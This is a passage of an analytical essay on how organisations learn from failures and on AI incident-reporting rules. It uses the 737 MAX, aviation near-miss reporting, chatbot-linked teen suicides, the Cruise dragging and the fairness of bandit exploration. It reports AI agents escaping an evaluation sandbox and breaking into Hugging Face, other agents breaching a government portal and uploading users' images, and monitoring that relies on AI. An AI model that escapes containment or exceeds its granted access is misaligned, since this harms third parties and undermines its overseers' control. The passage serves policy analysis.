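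Timing may explain part of the disagreement among the studies. Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2019), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, examined 4,306 heart operations at a large European hospital, measuring performance by how long patients stayed in hospital, not by survival. After a death, performance got worse in the short term and better in the long term, and the early decline was smaller in teams whose members knew one another well. This pattern would fit the transplant results, in which only the period right after a death looked worse.

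The kind of failure also seems to matter. Lapré and Cravey (2022), in *When Success Is Rare and Competitive*, analysed 21,487 entries by Formula One drivers between 1950 and 2017. Drivers became slightly more likely to win after their car had broken down, but not after they had crashed or collided. A team can usually trace a broken part to its cause without blaming the driver, whereas a driver can blame a collision on somebody else. An average driver had less than a 1% chance of winning the next race, and one breakdown raised that chance by a relative 1.9%. Lapré and Cravey also used running totals, so this result needs the same caution.

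*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a review of the field, gives another reason why the number of bad outcomes may be a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A patient can die after a faultless operation or survive a careless one. Staff who change a good procedure after an unlucky death may make it worse. Organisations can also lose real lessons over time. Software engineers who took part in *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) described losing knowledge when colleagues left and when records were scattered.

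None of this shows that organisations in general start or stop learning after a particular number of failures. Investigation probably matters more than the number. *My accident or yours* (2025), a study of American freight railways, found that companies learned from one another's accidents through outside bodies' recommendations and regulators' actions. Aviation has strong institutions of this kind, but in 2019 they did not prevent a second crash from a cause they had identified the year before.

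### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a software system called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor. That sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The same aircraft had a near miss the day before, when the same fault occurred with a different crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit. They cut the power to the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely at their destination. Indonesian investigators later found that the crew's report to the maintenance staff left out this step, so the next crew did not learn that cutting the power had worked.

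The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, recognised the problem quickly and issued an emergency order on November 7, nine days after the crash. If the aircraft kept pushing its nose down, pilots were to follow an existing procedure that included cutting power to the motor. The order did not name MCAS. Boeing began to redesign the software while airlines kept flying the aircraft.

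On December 3, FAA staff completed an internal risk analysis. They forecast about 15 more fatal crashes if nobody corrected the fault, assuming a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft with a life of about 45 years. A second MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure made the analysis public at a hearing in December 2019.

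Even after the regulator had forecast 15 crashes, waiting a few months for new software could look reasonable, because the forecast covered decades and a fleet that Boeing had mostly not yet built. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft is one for every 320. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, that is one crash in 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were in service that winter, so the fleet accumulated about 100 aircraft-years in the 14 weeks between the forecast and the second crash. On these rough figures, the chance of another crash during the wait was only about 1%.

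The MAX's short record suggested a much higher risk than forecast. Airlines had flown fewer than 300 of them for only 17 months before the first crash, or at most about 425 aircraft-years. One crash in that time is more than 20 times the forecast rate. A single crash is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but if the true rate had been as low as the forecast, the chance of a crash that early would have been 4% or less. The low forecast made sense only if the emergency order had made the aircraft much safer.

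There was little evidence that it had. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said at the hearing that the forecast assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault in flight by then, one had crashed and the other had a third pilot to help. The committee added in its final report in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. In the second crash, the Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the motor, as the order instructed, but they were flying too fast to move the controls by hand. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

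The first crash would have been enough only if the FAA had treated its interim order as an untested defence. It could have asked ordinary airline crews to handle the fault in a simulator, with all the alarms sounding, before relying on them to do so with passengers on board. It could also have grounded the aircraft until Boeing had replaced the software. Instead, it waited for evidence that the aircraft was dangerous and did not require evidence that the order worked. As late as March 12, 2019, two days after the second crash, the FAA said that it had found no basis for grounding the MAX.

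By November 2018, Boeing and the FAA knew that one faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down repeatedly on any aircraft in the fleet. There were still real arguments against grounding the fleet. Lion Air's maintenance had also contributed to the crash, and regulators who ground an aircraft after every accident will often ground a safe one. But these arguments would have been stronger if the cause had still been unknown.

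## How much harm reporting rules require

Most AI failures are much easier for a regulator to miss than the first 737 MAX crash was for the FAA, and the regulator often hears of one only if the developer reports it. Laws generally require a report only when a failure has done a certain amount of harm. Below that amount, a developer can fix a failure it knows about without having to tell regulators, other developers or the public.

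### Triggers and deadlines

The table compares the main rules with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary American scheme.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does a harmless failure count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | High-risk systems: 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise. Most powerful general-purpose models: "without undue delay" | No |
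| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after loss of control or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only deception |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same as California's | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only deception |
| US order on driverless-car crashes (as amended in 2025) | A crash with the driving system on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for others with more than $1,000 of damage | No |
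| ASRS | Any safety problem short of an accident | None, but reporting within 10 days can protect against a penalty | Yes |

Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's legislators replaced an earlier trigger of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, with California's definition. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027.

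A reporting rule can raise the recognition probability only for failures that meet its trigger, and the size of the increase depends on what the developer must establish before it has to report. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, a provider must report as soon as it has found a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that believes its product could not have caused the harm, as the Therac-25's maker did, may therefore never report it. The order on driverless cars avoids this problem by requiring a company to report a serious crash whether or not it thinks the software was to blame. The disadvantage is that regulators also receive many reports of crashes that other drivers caused.

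The rules also differ in when the deadline starts. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. In New York, the 72 hours start once a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. New York's rule should make it harder to put off a report until an internal investigation is complete. OpenAI did that in 2026, when it took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. Fischer and Presta report that the company later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner.

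Reporting deadlines don't help while a failure goes unnoticed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A product that fails ten times a day would fail about 600 times in two months without detection. Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three would prevent at most 120 failures, and only if the fix had to wait for the report.

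### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA and NASA set up ASRS in 1976, partly in response to this crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert people who can correct urgent hazards and publish what they learn. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental rule violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. ASRS has received more than two million reports.

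The scheme raises the recognition probability by counting failures that harmed nobody and by giving the person who saw the failure a reason to describe it candidly. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs. It may rise because the danger has grown or only because people are more willing to report.

### What a threshold does to the amount of harm

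The product from the earlier example fails ten times a day. Suppose each failure harms someone, one in a hundred causes death or serious injury, and nine near misses occur for every harmful failure. Suppose also that people recognise one in ten events of each kind, nobody acts until a regulator has five reports, and a fix then takes two weeks.

| Events that people must report | Harmful failures before the fifth report | Harmful failures in total | Days until the fix |
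|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury only | 5,000 | 5,140 | 514 |
| Any harm | 50 | 190 | 19 |
| Any harm or near miss | 5 | 145 | 14.5 |

These figures exaggerate the difference in some respects. People notice severe injuries more readily than minor ones, and if they recognise half of the severe ones, the 5,000 falls to 1,000. They may also ignore most near misses. If they recognise only 2%, about 18 harmful failures, rather than five, occur before the fifth report. Most importantly, a developer can act on complaints that the law does not require it to pass on, so the threshold matters most when it does not act or when other companies' products have the same fault.

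Reporting near misses as well reduces the total only from 190 to 145 here, because most of the harm occurs while people are preparing the fix. The benefit is much larger for a rare failure. If a harmful failure occurs once every ten days, with near misses included the fifth report arrives after 50 days instead of 500, and the expected total falls from about 51 to about six.

### The Hugging Face breach

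In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation of its AI agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them away from real systems. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report and allowed the evaluation organisation METR to investigate.

California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published that September. SB 53 has four triggers, and it is easy to see why three of them did not apply:

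- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that define it, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.
- Loss of control of a model also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the law defines that risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
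- A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury. The model must have used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception trigger arguably applied. Its exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception might not have covered this one, since a test of hacking ability is not necessarily designed to do that. The agents would still have had to deceive OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is largely a matter of judgement. The rule on loss of control is harder to defend, because it does not require a developer to tell the state when it loses control of a model that then breaks into another company, as long as nobody is hurt.

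OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably fell outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious breach.

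According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began to investigate the breach.

Other developers learned from the breach mainly because it became public. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. One public report of a failure that injured nobody seems to have made developers across the industry more likely to recognize such incidents. No American law had required that report. Fischer and Presta found that by the end of November no such breakout had clearly met the state laws' definition.

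### Proposals and federal requests

The AI governance think tank GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as failures during training, evaluation and internal use. Either change could have brought the Hugging Face breach within California's law, depending on how legislators drafted it. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and better ways of tracing an action to the agent responsible. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the industry. Governments would test *safe harbours*, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they disclose, to encourage early and candid reports.

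US federal agencies have moved in a similar direction since October 2026, mostly without legal force. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report any incident with their models without delay and to repair the damage promptly. Hoefer reports that it then put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Fischer and Presta write that, as of late November, no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

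The day after that appointment, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test advanced agents. These include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Such an event counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. They define a near miss separately, as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have counted as a control incident.

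The practices also address detection, including monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work. Detection may matter more than the definitions. METR's president told Congress that developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed sharing incident information among the areas that still needed work.

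### What public databases can teach

Researchers have built public databases of AI incidents, partly to fill the gaps in official reporting. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for incidents, and the AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, described such databases as relying mainly on reports from citizens, data entry by volunteers, and inconsistent donations.

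These records can show that a failure mode exists and how it led to harm, which is often enough for a developer to test its own product for the same fault. They are much less useful for estimating how common a failure is. Journalists have to hear about a failure before they can report it, so the databases contain more dramatic and visible failures than quiet ones. They also do not record how often people used the product safely. A rising count can reflect more failures, more use or more press interest. Journalists also rarely have the internal logs that would show why a system failed.

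The gap between recorded and actual events may be very large. Mawson (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred in the summer of 2026 alone. If all 30 records were escapes from that summer, which they were not, they would be 10% of 300 escapes or 1% of 3,000. The researchers' figures are guesses, so these percentages only illustrate how large the gap could be.

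It also matters whether cases or failure modes are counted. Mawson mentions that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to external platforms. That is more cases than the whole Vienna database contains, but they may all belong to one failure mode. Sorting records by failure mode would help, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes to all of its records.

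A complete database reduces harm only if somebody uses it. Reporting comes in the middle of the seven steps from a failure to a working defence. The manufacturer and the regulators both learned of the Hamilton overdose, but four more overdoses followed. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and, from 2027, to publish an anonymised annual summary. It does not require the office to investigate the cause of an incident or check that the developer has fixed the fault. Another developer with the same fault might wait a year for the summary and then find too little detail to act on.

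### Low thresholds or high ones

Another argument for a low threshold, besides speed, is that the amount of harm a failure does is partly luck, as the two crews approaching Washington showed. A rule that requires reports only after serious harm misses most of the chances to learn the same lesson without that harm. For a failure that could kill thousands of people, the first required report would come far too late.

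One objection is that regulators would receive too many reports to read. In the example above, 90 near misses a day from a single failure mode would produce about 33,000 reports a year if people noticed and reported all of them. Sorting them would be expensive for companies and regulators, and an important report could go unread. This is a good argument against requiring a separate report for every event, but a weaker one against requiring one prompt report for each new failure mode, followed by monthly totals. The order on driverless cars already separates urgent reports from monthly ones.

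Low thresholds also increase companies' legal exposure, because a candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. California and New York exempt reports from public-records requests, but that exemption alone does not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own documents. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours as a remedy. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith.

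Safe harbours could make it harder for injured people to obtain compensation. Aviation is an imperfect precedent because ASRS mainly protects individual workers, who often report problems they did not create and cannot fix, whereas an AI developer designs the product and profits from it. A narrower safe harbour could stop regulators from using a promptly filed report to impose a penalty, while leaving victims free to sue and to use other evidence.

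Reports can also contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Confidential reporting reduces this danger but keeps the lesson from other developers who may need it. A body like NASA could share the relevant details privately with companies at risk, well before any public summary.

A low threshold may discourage companies from looking for failures. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting incidents. Both states' deadlines depend on what the developer has discovered, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. New York's fines for failing to report, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are small for a large developer and do not solve this problem. Requirements to monitor systems and keep records would help more, as would reports from people outside the company, which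 both states accept. Outside reports are particularly useful for open models that others run on their own computers, because the developer may never see those failures.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A combination seems better than a single threshold. Rules could require a short confidential report on new failure modes even when nobody was hurt, and add an independent investigation for serious harm or a serious loss of control. The extra reports would be most valuable for rare failures and for faults that several developers share, and would add little when a developer has already found a frequent fault and is repairing it.

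## Who is harmed before the lesson is learned

The estimate k/d + L × T counts failures without regard to who suffers them. Four groups bear the cost, and one person can belong to more than one:

- *Willing early users* chose a new product and had some idea that it might fail, like a programmer who signs up for a test version.
- *Vulnerable users* also chose the product, but are less able to notice a failure or withstand it. Children and people in a mental health crisis are examples.
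- *Bystanders* did not choose the product at all.
- *People whose harm is seldom recognised* may be users or bystanders. Someone whose job application a faulty program rejects may never learn that a program read it.

Suppose the product that fails ten times a day fails equally often for two groups, and people recognise 19% of failures in one group and 1% in the other. The average recognition rate is still 10%, so the expected total is still 190 failures, 95 in each group. But 19 of every 20 recognised incidents come from the first group, and the second group gets a fix only because other people complained.

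If the fault affects only the second group, it causes five failures a day, and the fifth recognised incident comes after 500 failures. The total is 570 failures over 114 days. The same fault in the first group alone would cause about 96 failures over 19 days.

### What incident records show

Most publicly recorded incidents with generative AI harmed people who were not using it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents from two public databases by the kind of harm, the people affected and what went wrong. Impersonation was the most common harm, with 108 cases, followed by political manipulation, with 95. In 198 incidents, somebody used the system maliciously, often to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos).

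In many of these incidents the system did what its user wanted, so they were not malfunctions. When users themselves were harmed, the most common cause was a false statement the system presented as fact. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out that developers who test only whether a model's answers are accurate and acceptable will protect mainly its users.

The sample, like other records built from press reports, is a poor guide to how common each harm is. The researchers also assumed the worst plausible outcome when a report left the outcome unclear. Harm that builds up slowly hardly appears. Among the 499 incidents, they recorded one case each of addiction, over-reliance and self-harm.

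The answer may be different for AI in general. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues cite an analysis of 639 incidents with all kinds of AI, in which the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. That analysis used language models to sort the reports, so some of the difference may come from the method. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found a more even split among 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Members of the public were harmed in 39% of them, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, and one incident could count in several categories. They defined the public as people doing ordinary things they cannot avoid, such as walking down a street or crossing a border.

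Children are often harmed by systems they never used. In the 1,331 incidents that *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers, the largest category of harm to the individual child was damage to dignity and identity, with 475 cases, 316 of which involved sexualised depictions. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls into fake nude images. Age checks or warnings in the app would not have protected the girls, because they weren't the ones using it. In another case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him.

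Psychological harm was the second largest category, with 409 cases, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The researchers classified only 196 of the 1,331 incidents as mainly failures of the model's behaviour or technology, and attributed 779 to how people had designed, deployed or governed the product around the model. Two people coding the same incidents agreed only moderately on the failure mode, so the last two figures are provisional.

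### Whose harm gets a response

Developers rarely explain in public what they have learned from an incident. Since 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database have tried to tag official responses, and by March 2025 they had tagged at least one for 48 of the 962 incidents. When Richards and colleagues read these responses, they found only five statements that a developer or operator had volunteered. All five promised improvement, but none explained what the organisation had learned or would do differently. Companies may have fixed faults without announcing it.

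The likelihood of a response also seems to depend on who the victim is. The same company developed and operated the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a response, even though responsibility ought to be easy to assign in such cases. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do. Microsoft began a formal investigation within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation, but published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to the public in 2016.

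Harm to bystanders can still draw a strong reaction when it is visible and other people campaign for them. After reports in 2023 of fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, police investigated and politicians called for new laws, although nobody had publicly identified the developer of the tool used to make them. This reaction could lead to legal protection without giving any developer the information needed to fix a product.

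### Chatbots and the deaths of teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. Both families sued. The table lists the main events alongside the safeguards that the two companies announced or introduced in the same month.

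| Date | Event | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | None announced |
| October 2024 | His mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces stricter content limits for minors and a reminder after an hour of use; it has recently added a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI over other harms | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
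| March 2025 | – | Character.AI offers parents weekly summaries of use |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | None announced |
| August 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promises changes |
| September 2025 | Another family sues Character.AI over a death in 2023 | OpenAI introduces parental controls, including alerts about possible acute distress |
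| November 2025 | Seven more plaintiffs sue OpenAI | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages so that it can apply protections for teenagers |

Most of the delay came before the deaths became public. Garcia sued almost eight months after her son died, and Character.AI announced its first changes at about the same time. The Raines sued 137 days after their son's death, and OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days later. This suggests that the companies could build at least some of the safeguards within weeks, though they may already have been working on them before the lawsuits. Character.AI did not end open-ended chat for minors, the most restrictive measure, until 13 months after Garcia's suit.

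Setzer's death may not have been the first of its kind. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had also used Character.AI, died by suicide in November 2023, months before the case that drew public attention to the risk. Her family sued nearly two years after her death, alleging that the app contributed to it.

Garcia's suit had been public for more than five months when Adam Raine died. Whether OpenAI should have learned from it depends partly on how broadly one defines the failure. A persona that acts as a romantic partner differs from a general assistant that helps with homework, but the lawsuits describe a failure that both products could share, in which a chatbot continues an intimate conversation with a teenager in danger and nobody else finds out. This broader definition would have given other developers a reason to check their own products in 2024.

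*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* classifies Setzer's case, based on press coverage, as over-reliance or misleading human-like design. The researchers argue that a filter that checks one message at a time can miss this kind of harm, because every message may be acceptable on its own while the relationship as a whole becomes dangerous. They propose assessing whole sessions, giving guardians some visibility and requiring escalation when a child seems to be at risk.

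The complaint by Raine's parents alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nobody ended the conversations or alerted his family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its protections. If both accounts of the records are accurate, the software detected danger many times without bringing in a person who could act, so detection may not have been the main problem. Raine's father learned of the conversations only after his son's death, when he looked through his son's phone.

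Suicides also happen without chatbots, so the number of chatbot users who die by suicide does not show how many of those deaths a chatbot contributed to. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. ChatGPT may also have helped some of them. Chat logs are unusually detailed evidence of what happened before a death, but they cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

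The parties settled, so no jury decided whether Character.AI contributed to Setzer's death. A judge had earlier allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, without ruling on whether they were true. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and trouble earning revenue. Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company and leaves people with unpaid claims competing with its other creditors.

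Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints at around the same time. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a further case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The claims in all of these cases are allegations.

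The safeguards also reflect whose deaths drew attention. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died by suicide in July 2025, and his family was among those that sued OpenAI that November. Parental controls would not have covered him. OpenAI has changed how its models respond to distress in users of any age, but the measures that involve another person began with teenagers.

### The pedestrian dragged by a Cruise car

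On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise later found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. It was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, which is normally sensible but dangerous if someone is underneath the car. The company estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly five million miles without a human driver by then. Under the rule of three, even if no such crash had occurred over that distance, the record would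 have shown only that they happened less than about once every 1.7 million miles.

People at Cruise recognised the failure within hours, because the car's cameras had recorded it, but regulators did not get a full account. These are the main dates:

- **October 3:** Cruise met regulators and tried to show them the video, but its staff did not explain that the car had dragged the woman. Its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also left this out.
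- **October 24:** California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, having obtained the full video about 11 days earlier.
- **October 26:** Cruise stopped driverless operation in its other cities.
- **November 7:** Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a crash.

For more than three weeks, the company kept driverless cars on public roads with a fault that it knew had injured someone. The fault was rare, so another such crash in that time was unlikely. The omission was still dangerous because it denied regulators the information they needed to decide whether to accept the risk.

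The facts about disclosure are better established than those in the chatbot cases. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the October 3 meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that the company's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine, on top of a $1.5 million NHTSA penalty for incomplete reporting.

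The woman had not ordered a ride, accepted any terms or benefited from the car. She could not have avoided the risk by declining to use the product, even if driverless cars injured fewer people overall than human drivers. The new software protected only people who might later be in her position.

### Why efficient learning can concentrate harm

Unlike Cruise, which did not choose who would reveal its fault, some systems decide which users will try an uncertain option. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (2019) describes how the person who tries the option bears all of the loss if it turns out badly, while the benefit is spread over many later users.

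Mathematicians study this choice as a *bandit problem*, named after "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown average payouts and repeatedly chooses which one to play. Playing the machine that looks best earns money now, but trying another might reveal a better one. A doctor choosing between new drugs and a website owner choosing which page to show face the same problem.

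*Regret* is the expected loss from not having known the best option at the start. If μ* is the average result of the best option and μₜ that of the option chosen in round t, the regret after T rounds is the sum of the differences:

(μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + … + (μ* − μ_T)

Suppose one drug cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%. Each patient who gets the worse drug adds 0.1 to the regret, so ten such patients add up to one lost cure on average. An algorithm with low regret harms few people in total, but the total does not show who they are.

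Baek and Farias (2021) proved in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that minimizing total regret can require the worst-off group to do the exploring. In their simplest example, two groups can both use option 1, whose value is unknown. Group A also has option 2, and group B has option 3. In one of their simulations, the average results of the three options were 0, 0.5 and 0.7. On average, a member of A who tries option 1 gets 0.5 less than from option 2, while a member of B gets 0.7 less than from option 3. The way to learn about option 1 with the least regret is therefore to test it only on A, the worse-off group.

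The cost can be calculated. If results vary with a standard deviation of 1, a good algorithm needs about 2 ln T/Δ² trials to rule out an option that is worse than the best one by Δ. Alone, A would need 8 ln T trials, and B about 4.1 ln T. When the groups share information, A's trials are enough for both. Baek and Farias's formulas give these long-run losses, in multiples of ln T:

| Arrangement | Loss to A | Loss to B | Total |
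|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

When total regret is as low as possible, B avoids its entire loss and A gains nothing from sharing. Baek and Farias proved that this holds generally in their basic model. If one group's best available option is worse than every other group's, any policy with the lowest possible long-run regret leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone.

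This can happen without anyone intending it. A standard algorithm gives each option an optimistic score, which rises slowly while the option goes untried and falls when a trial has a disappointing result. The algorithm tries option 1 on a member of A when option 1's score passes 0.5, but on a member of B only when it passes 0.7. Each trial on A lowers the score again, so it almost never reaches the 0.7 needed for a trial on B.

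The *Nash bargaining solution* in the last row maximises the product of the groups' gains compared with learning alone. The product is zero if any group gains nothing, so the lowest-regret policy, which leaves a group with no gain, gets the worst possible score on this measure of fairness. In the example, the bargaining solution gives B about a quarter of the trials and raises the total loss by 10% in the long run. In the paper's 3,000-round simulation, the increase was 4.7%.

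Baek and Farias also applied the theory to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. Using records of 5,700 patients, they calculated how much each of three racial groups would lose while an algorithm learned to choose a low, medium or high dose. When the total loss was minimized, groups A and B each avoided about 93% of the loss they would have had alone, but group C avoided only 10%. The bargaining solution raised C's share to 31%, lowered B's to 66% and reduced the total benefit by 0.8%. When they divided patients by age instead, the bargaining solution reduced the total benefit by about 6%.

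These are calculations from old records, and no patient received a dose chosen by the algorithm. The model counts every wrong dose category as the same kind of error, although too much warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding and too little can allow a clot. Fairness had only a small downside in this example, but that may not be true for other treatments.

### When more users make things worse

Sharing information can hurt people, because one group's presence can lead an algorithm to experiment on another. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a navigation app that chooses between two bridges.

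In their example, 95% of users are in a majority that can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty can take either. An algorithm that favours the option it has less data on soon has more data on the top bridge from the majority's trips, so it sends the minority users who have a choice over the bottom bridge. Without the majority, it would have had more data on the bottom bridge and sent them over the top one.

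The majority's presence makes the minority worse off if the top bridge is faster and better off if the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes for the minority, because the bridges are too similar to tell apart in the time available.

This result depends on special conditions. Baek and Farias call the example "somewhat pathological", because the difference between the bridges is tied to a fixed number of rounds, and the harm disappears in their model as the number of rounds grows without limit. Raghavan and colleagues themselves found that the harm nearly disappears when users' circumstances vary enough. An algorithm can then choose whatever looks best for each user and learn from the variety, without deliberate experiments.

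### Early patients and late arrivals

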